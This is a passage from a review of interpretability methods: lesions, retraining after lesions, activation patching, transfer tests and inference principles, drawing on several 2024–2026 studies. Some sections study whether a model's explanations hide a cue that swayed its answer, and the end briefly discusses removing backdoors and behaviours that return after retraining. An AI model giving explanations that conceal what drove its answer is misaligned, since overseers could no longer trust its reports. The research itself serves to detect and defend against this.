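Earlier work had found that a model can keep using the same procedure while the heads that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Performance on the Mary-and-John task did not collapse, because other heads took over the role.

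The researchers checked whether the algorithm had changed by working out its steps in the finished model and measuring each step's importance at earlier checkpoints. For the last step, they lesioned the heads that copy the right name or suppress the wrong one, and calculated the damage as a share of the damage from lesioning every component that could do that work. This share stayed above 70% once the circuit had formed. The shares for the algorithm's earlier steps were generally above 50%.

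This analysis also works backward from the finished model, but it is less likely to miss changes than tracking a fixed list of heads. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads for each role separately at each checkpoint, and they included components outside the proposed algorithm in the denominator of each share. If an early model had used a very different method, the shares should have been low. With shares of 50% to 70%, a second method could still be operating alongside the first, and the researchers caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

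### Training with heads disabled

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether a model can learn without particular heads. The model was a very small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each input contained two labelled images, followed by a third image that matched one of them, and the model had to output the matching label. The labels were random for each input, so the model had to copy the answer from the input instead of memorising it.

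In the finished model, lesioning any single second-layer head other than head 3 had almost no effect. Accuracy was about 98% both without head 3 and with head 3 as the only second-layer head. The other seven heads could together replace head 3, the strongest, although the single-head lesions alone might suggest that those seven were useless.

Singh and colleagues then retrained the model eight times from the same starting weights, each time leaving a different second-layer head working and disabling the other seven throughout training. All eight models learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the model with all its heads. Any one second-layer head was therefore enough for learning, and no particular one was necessary. In the notation above, $L_0$ was close to zero for each set of seven disabled heads. It would have been large if the researchers had stopped training before the slower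 models caught up, so a claim that a model cannot learn without a component should state how long the model was trained.

The order in which heads developed also depended on which other heads were present. Head 1 was the second to develop in the full model but among the slowest to learn when it was the only head. A head's importance in an ordinary run therefore poorly predicts how well the model would learn with only that head.

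The researchers also did the opposite of a lesion by supplying part of the computation ready-made throughout training. Normally, the model's performance stayed flat for a long time and then improved suddenly. When they supplied everything needed to find the matching image, performance improved smoothly as the model learned to copy the label. This suggests that the sudden improvement happens because several parts have to develop together. It is stronger evidence for this explanation than seeing those parts appear at about the same time in checkpoints.

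Singh and colleagues studied one artificial task, so each remaining head had only that task to learn. In a language model, a head that takes over induction might lose another function, and the loss might appear only on other tests. The result makes it plausible, but does not show, that specific heads are replaceable in larger models.

### Retraining a language model after a lesion

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) comes closer to testing this in language models. The researchers trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label names in text, including place names. They then ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names, zeroed the weights of the top half, and retrained the models. DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Neurons in earlier layers had become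 more responsive to place names, and neurons that relearned the concept had often responded to related words before.

This is good evidence that the ability can return quickly, but weaker evidence that other neurons took it over. Lo and colleagues tracked the pruned neurons as they relearned concepts, so the lesion apparently did not stay in place during retraining. Some of the recovery could therefore come from the pruned neurons.

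The controls also make it hard to argue that the chosen neurons were especially necessary in DistilGPT2. Removing random neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than removing the same number of neurons chosen for place names caused. After eight passes of retraining, the randomly damaged model reached 0.453, slightly better than before the lesion. The original model had received only three passes of training on the task, so part of the improvement may come from the additional training.

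Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to retrain language models while keeping lesioned components off. Related studies change what the model trains on instead. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) varies the amount of induction data used to train models with up to a billion parameters, but lesions their induction heads only during testing. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reduces the pressure to learn copying during training. These approaches can show how training affects a function, but not whether a model can learn it without particular heads.

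A stronger experiment would have four steps:

1. Lesion the chosen components and keep them disabled throughout retraining.
2. Give an intact copy of the model the same extra training, to separate recovery from ordinary improvement.
3. Retrain a third copy with a matched control lesion, and compare how quickly the two damaged models recover.
4. Sweep the recovered model for components that have become more important, then lesion those.

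The choice of training data matters in the last step, the migration check. Retraining on thousands of Mary-and-John prompts could teach the model a shortcut for those prompts, so retraining on ordinary text would be a fairer test of whether the general ability returns.

### The argument from missing adaptation

*The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to judging claims about circuits, argues that lesions in language models are weak evidence because the model has no time to adapt. The damage might occur because the network could not reroute at short notice, rather than because the component is irreplaceable. The guide claims that animals and people, by contrast, cannot adapt to lesions and that their deficits are permanent.

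Brains do reorganise after injury, so the contrast is wrong. In the zebra finches described earlier, the deficit from a permanent lesion later went away, and people often regain some language in the months after a stroke. Even if the contrast were right, it would not support the argument, because a lesion would have the same weakness in brains and models if neither could adapt. The real difference is that an injured brain keeps learning, while a lesioned model usually has fixed weights and can respond only through connections it already has.

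Whether fixed weights make a model lesion weak evidence depends on the claim. They are an advantage if the claim is that the trained model relies on a head, because retraining would produce a different model. That model's recovery would not change the fact that the original relied on the head. But a lesion without retraining is very weak evidence that no model of this kind could do the task without the head.

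*The Neuroscience Lens* proposes a reverse test: train the behaviour away and see whether the component changes. For example, one could train a model to stop doing the Mary-and-John task, then check whether its name movers can still copy names. A change in those heads would strengthen the evidence linking them to the task, especially if similar heads did not change. But the test can easily miss a real link. Training might leave the name movers intact and change a later layer so that it cancels their output. The behaviour would then disappear even though the heads that used to produce it still worked.

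## Tests of what a necessary component does

A migration check tests whether other components have taken over a lesioned component's job, which requires knowing what the job was. The lesion alone does not show this. Suppose that zeroing one head makes a model fail the Mary-and-John task. The head might write the answer, "Mary", to the residual stream. It might supply information that a later head uses to select which position to copy from. Or it might add nearly the same vector on every prompt, which keeps activations in a range that later layers need. The logit difference could fall by the same amount in all three cases.

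### Moving an activation to another prompt

Activation patching can distinguish these roles. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves the component's output, then runs the model on a target prompt with the saved output in place of the component's own. A counterfactual lesion uses this operation to measure how much support the original answer loses. A cross-prompt transfer test uses it with source and target prompts that require different answers or operations, to check which answer the model gives instead.

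Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the target and "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" as the source. Each role predicts a different answer on the target:

| Role of the head | What its output contributes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the answer | The name "Anna" | Anna |
| Routes information | An instruction to copy the second name | John |
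| Keeps activations in range | Nearly the same vector as on any prompt | Mary |

If the source mentioned Tom and John instead of Tom and Anna, the first two roles would both predict "John" and the test could not distinguish them.

### Heads that failed to transfer an operation

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to attention heads in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The prompts covered five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Factual questions served as a sixth kind for comparison. The tests were:

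1. Zero each head and measure how far the right answer's log-probability falls. Subtract the largest fall on any other kind of prompt, and use the result to choose up to five heads.
2. Train a simple probe to read the kind of prompt, or the operation it asks for, from the heads' outputs.
3. Lesion the heads again, but restore their normal outputs either only on the prompt or only where the model produces the answer.
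4. Take the heads' outputs from a prompt that asks for one operation, such as adding hours to a time, and insert them in a prompt that asks for another, such as subtracting hours.

In 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, the first test found a set of heads that mattered mainly for one kind of prompt. Quirke ran the full transfer test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations that involve computation. The main results cover nine cases: seven single heads and two sets of five heads.

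| Test | Cases that passed |
|---|---|
| The lesion mainly damages one kind of prompt | 9 of 9 |
| A probe can read task information from the output | 9 of 9 |
| Restoring the output on the prompt repairs at least 70% of the damage | 8 of 9 |
| The output transfers the operation to another prompt | 0 of 8 |

The case that failed the third test is an arithmetic head in Qwen. It matters almost only where the model produces its answer, so it is a poor candidate for carrying the requested operation.

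Three controls help interpret any change after a transfer. In the same-computation control, the source requires the same operation as the target but differs in other ways. In the same-answer control, the source requires a different operation that has the same answer. The random control inserts a random change of matching size. Transferring a head that carries the operation should move the model towards the source's answer more than any of these controls does.

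The clock-time head in Qwen shows why the controls matter. Restoring its output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from lesioning it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. When Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. The same-computation control raised the log-probability even more, by 1.338, so the increase is not evidence that the head transferred addition. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely, so the head's output seems to carry a broad mixture of information about the source prompt.

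Two other cases, both from Mistral's comparison prompts, failed for the same reason. In the remaining five cases, the transfer either had almost no effect or made the source's answer less likely.

The first three tests are weaker evidence of a role than the table suggests. The outputs of randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as clearly as those of the selected heads. For Mistral's comparison prompts, a probe on the five selected heads together identified the kind of prompt with 91% accuracy. But a probe on the top-ranked head alone identified the particular comparison with only 4% accuracy, so there was little reason to expect that head to transfer a comparison. Restoring a head's output only on the prompt shows when the head matters but not what it contributes, because restoring the output everywhere would just undo the lesion.

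The transfer failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because the target prompt still states its own operation and the other heads still process it. A head that supplies only part of the signal might not be able to change the result alone. Quirke checked the method on a function vector, which is a direction calculated from examples of a task and can make a model perform that task. Adding one to Qwen raised its success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero.

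In a toy model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention did override the prompt's operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two did not produce a compact signal to move. So nobody has shown that the method would detect an operation carried by a single head in a full-sized model. The results show that necessity, decoding and repair are not enough to establish that a head carries a transferable operation, but they do not rule out that some head does.

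### A message with a known role

Transfer results are easier to interpret when researchers know which roles a component could have. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built small language models whose modules can exchange information only through a shared channel, called a workspace. The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it.

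In these models, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both facts. The first module might send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up the location in its own memory. Or, if the first module can also access the locations, it might send the answer itself for the second to pass on. Cutting the channel between the modules would prevent an answer in both cases.

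He and Wu distinguish these possibilities by transplanting a message from another input. In the target input, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the source input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module does not use the transplanted message, the model should still output "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the model should output "kitchen". If it looks up the holder's name in its own memory, the model should output "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs and which He and Wu call the hybrid answer.

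They first tried the test on four small networks whose design fixed the role of the message, and it identified the role correctly in all 4,096 cases. They then compared two workspace models with the same architecture, in which the first module could read all the facts. They trained one of the models with the second module's facts scrambled, so that only the first module could work out the answer.

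| | Trained with scrambled facts | Trained with intact facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 512 | 511 | 512 |
| Correct with the channel zeroed | 45 | 121 |
| Source's answer after the transplant | 511 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the transplant | 0 | 512 |

Both models depended heavily on the channel, but its messages had opposite roles in the two models. An ordinary patching experiment could have missed this difference. When He and Wu used sources that differed only in who held the object, the source's answer and the hybrid answer were the same, and both models gave that answer every time.

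They then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer, on a task where they knew which token carried the information. The model first answers a question about ownership with a name, and the token for that name is the carrier. A later message shows a table of names and locker codes and asks for the code that belongs to the name in the previous answer.

He and Wu lesioned the carrier by replacing the information that later positions could read from it with averages in every layer. The number of correct answers out of 128 fell only from 100 to 69, so the model must have another way to get the answer. For example, it may work out the owner again from the earlier text. A lesion test alone would therefore understate how much the model uses the name.

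Transplanting the name from another conversation raised the number of hybrid answers, in which the model looked up the transplanted name in the target's own table, from 12 to 71. This shows that the model uses the content of the token even though it often doesn't need it. The lesion and transplant results aren't directly comparable, because the lesion removes information while the transplant adds information that conflicts with the rest of the conversation. The researchers also made the two changes at different places in the network.

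Two further tests examined how the transplanted name had changed the answer in 72 cases. He and Wu first left the transplanted name in place but restored the original attention weights at the answer position in the last eight layers (20 to 27, counting from 0). The original answer returned in 71 cases. They then inserted only the changed attention weights into an ordinary run, which reproduced the transplant's answer, also in 71 cases. Random changes of the same size restored the original answer in 12 cases and reproduced the transplant's answer in 9. The name therefore has mainly a routing role, directing attention to a row of the table.

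Zeroing can be even more misleading. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples. When the workspace was then zeroed, the two models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. Yet transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise. When workspace content from other inputs was inserted, the models lost 96 and 84 correct answers. Training had prepared these models for zeros in particular, so zeroing was an especially weak test of whether they used the workspace.

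The three-answer design requires a task in which each possible role predicts a definite answer. This is easy to arrange with invented people and locker codes, but much harder for a behaviour such as sycophancy.

### Generic and cue-specific effects

Patching can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to what the transplanted activation represents. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this problem while asking whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused that answer. The prompts were multiple-choice questions preceded by a claim that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert, but the computation that produced them could still have used the cue.

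To test this, Eftekharizadeh took activations from the run in which the model answers and inserted them into the run in which it explains the answer. The effect was measured on a scale where 1 is the change that comes from actually rewriting the cue to name another option. Let $\Delta_X$ be the effect of activations from the original cue and $\Delta_{X'}$ the effect of activations from a cue naming another wrong option. The generic part $G$ and the cue-specific part $C$ are then

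$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2} \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

In the first experiment, the effects were 0.194 and 0.189, so the generic part $G$ was about 0.19 and the cue-specific part $C$ about −0.003. If the explanation used the cue, the effect should have depended on which option the expert named, but it hardly did. Only $C$ tests this prediction. Inserting any unusual activation could produce $G$, so the effect of 0.194 is not good evidence on its own that the explanation uses the cue.

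Most of the 0.19 came from an alignment mistake. The comparison prompt had no cue and was therefore shorter, so activations ended up at the wrong token positions. Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length and repeated the experiment. The generic part fell to −0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.035, and the cue-specific part was −0.001, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.011. The corrected interval for the generic part includes zero, although the paper's main text calls that part clearly nonzero. The interval excluded zero only in a sham condition, in which the expert recommended a nonexistent option. There the generic part was −0.053 and the cue-specific part was still close to zero.

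Another experiment removed a direction that encodes which option the cue named. In Llama-3.2-3B, this direction captured about 95% of the variance in how activations changed with the cue. Removing it moved the prediction by 0.28% of the natural change, more than removing a random direction with similar geometry did. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction in the same way but with scrambled cue labels. Removing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect was probably not specific to the cue. A random direction alone would have been too lenient a control.

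A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the required tests when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue information instead of removing it. The effect was only 0.05% of the natural change, and the edit was about three times the size of the scrambled control's and twelve times the size of the random control's. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining. The result could therefore reflect the size of the edit or the expert's disagreement rather than which option the expert named.

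The explanations may still depend on the cue despite the negative results, because the edits changed the encoded direction at only one token position. The sentence about the expert remained in the prompt, so the model could still use it at later positions. Eftekharizadeh therefore takes a failed control to show only that use of the cue is "not established".

### Which inferences a lesion permits

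Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability needs explicit rules for moving from evidence like this to claims about mechanisms. Besides the dependence on measurement discussed earlier, they propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of neurons, heads, circuits or some other unit as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a model represents from information it uses.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its role.
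4. Distinguish the roles of components from the way those components depend on one another.
5. Check which parts of an explanation remain stable under other conditions, and reconsider the choice of unit if necessary.

They point out that neuroscience had the same problem with brain regions that respond to faces. Damaging or stimulating these regions affected face perception. This showed that the regions matter for face perception, but not what they compute or how later regions use the result.

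Under the third principle, researchers can conclude that a component is causally relevant if a lesion to it damages a behaviour. To infer the component's role, they must also state what operation it performs and predict the effects, such as which later activations should change and which should stay the same. The experiment must also distinguish between rival explanations.

A single drop in accuracy is compatible with too many accounts to show what a component does, but lesions can still provide evidence of its role when they are compared or combined. For example, comparing zeroing with mean ablation can show that a head's contribution is fairly constant, which counts against the head carrying a different answer each time. Joint lesions can show how components depend on one another, as silencing one or both halves of the motor-planning area did in mice.

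He and Wu's experiments come close to meeting the standard. They predicted a different answer for each role, then tested whether the message worked by changing what the second module retrieved. Quirke's results show that the tested outputs did not transfer an operation under those conditions, but not what the heads do instead.

The principles are sensible but less exact than the word "logic" suggests. They do not specify how large an effect must be or how many rival explanations a researcher must exclude. An experiment may also rule out every proposed role and still miss the real one. The principles are most useful for exposing unsupported steps in an argument, such as concluding that a model selects addition in a particular head because lesioning that head harms addition.

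### When necessity is enough

Researchers do not always need to know what a component does. To remove a behaviour, they need to know that disabling a set of components stops it and leaves other abilities intact. The backdoor removal by Masiak and colleagues would be useful even if nobody knew what each removed unit did.

The evidence needed depends on how the result will be used. A lesion that stops a behaviour on 100 similar prompts may fail to stop it on prompts where the model uses another route, so the test should include varied prompts and a search for backup components. Anyone who plans to train the model further also needs to check whether the behaviour returns, as the removed ability largely did when Lo and colleagues retrained their models.

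Knowing that a component is necessary helps less with correcting a behaviour than with removing it. In the sign-error experiments, the intervention that flipped wrong minus signs in Llama also ruined nearly all of its correct ones in determinants. Correcting a stored fact also requires knowing which component supplies it. He and Wu changed the facts in one module at a time in the two models that differed only in training data. The answer followed the first module's facts in 1,168 of 1,171 cases in one model, and the second module's facts in all 1,171 cases in the other. Zeroing the channel would disable either model but would not show which module's facts to edit.
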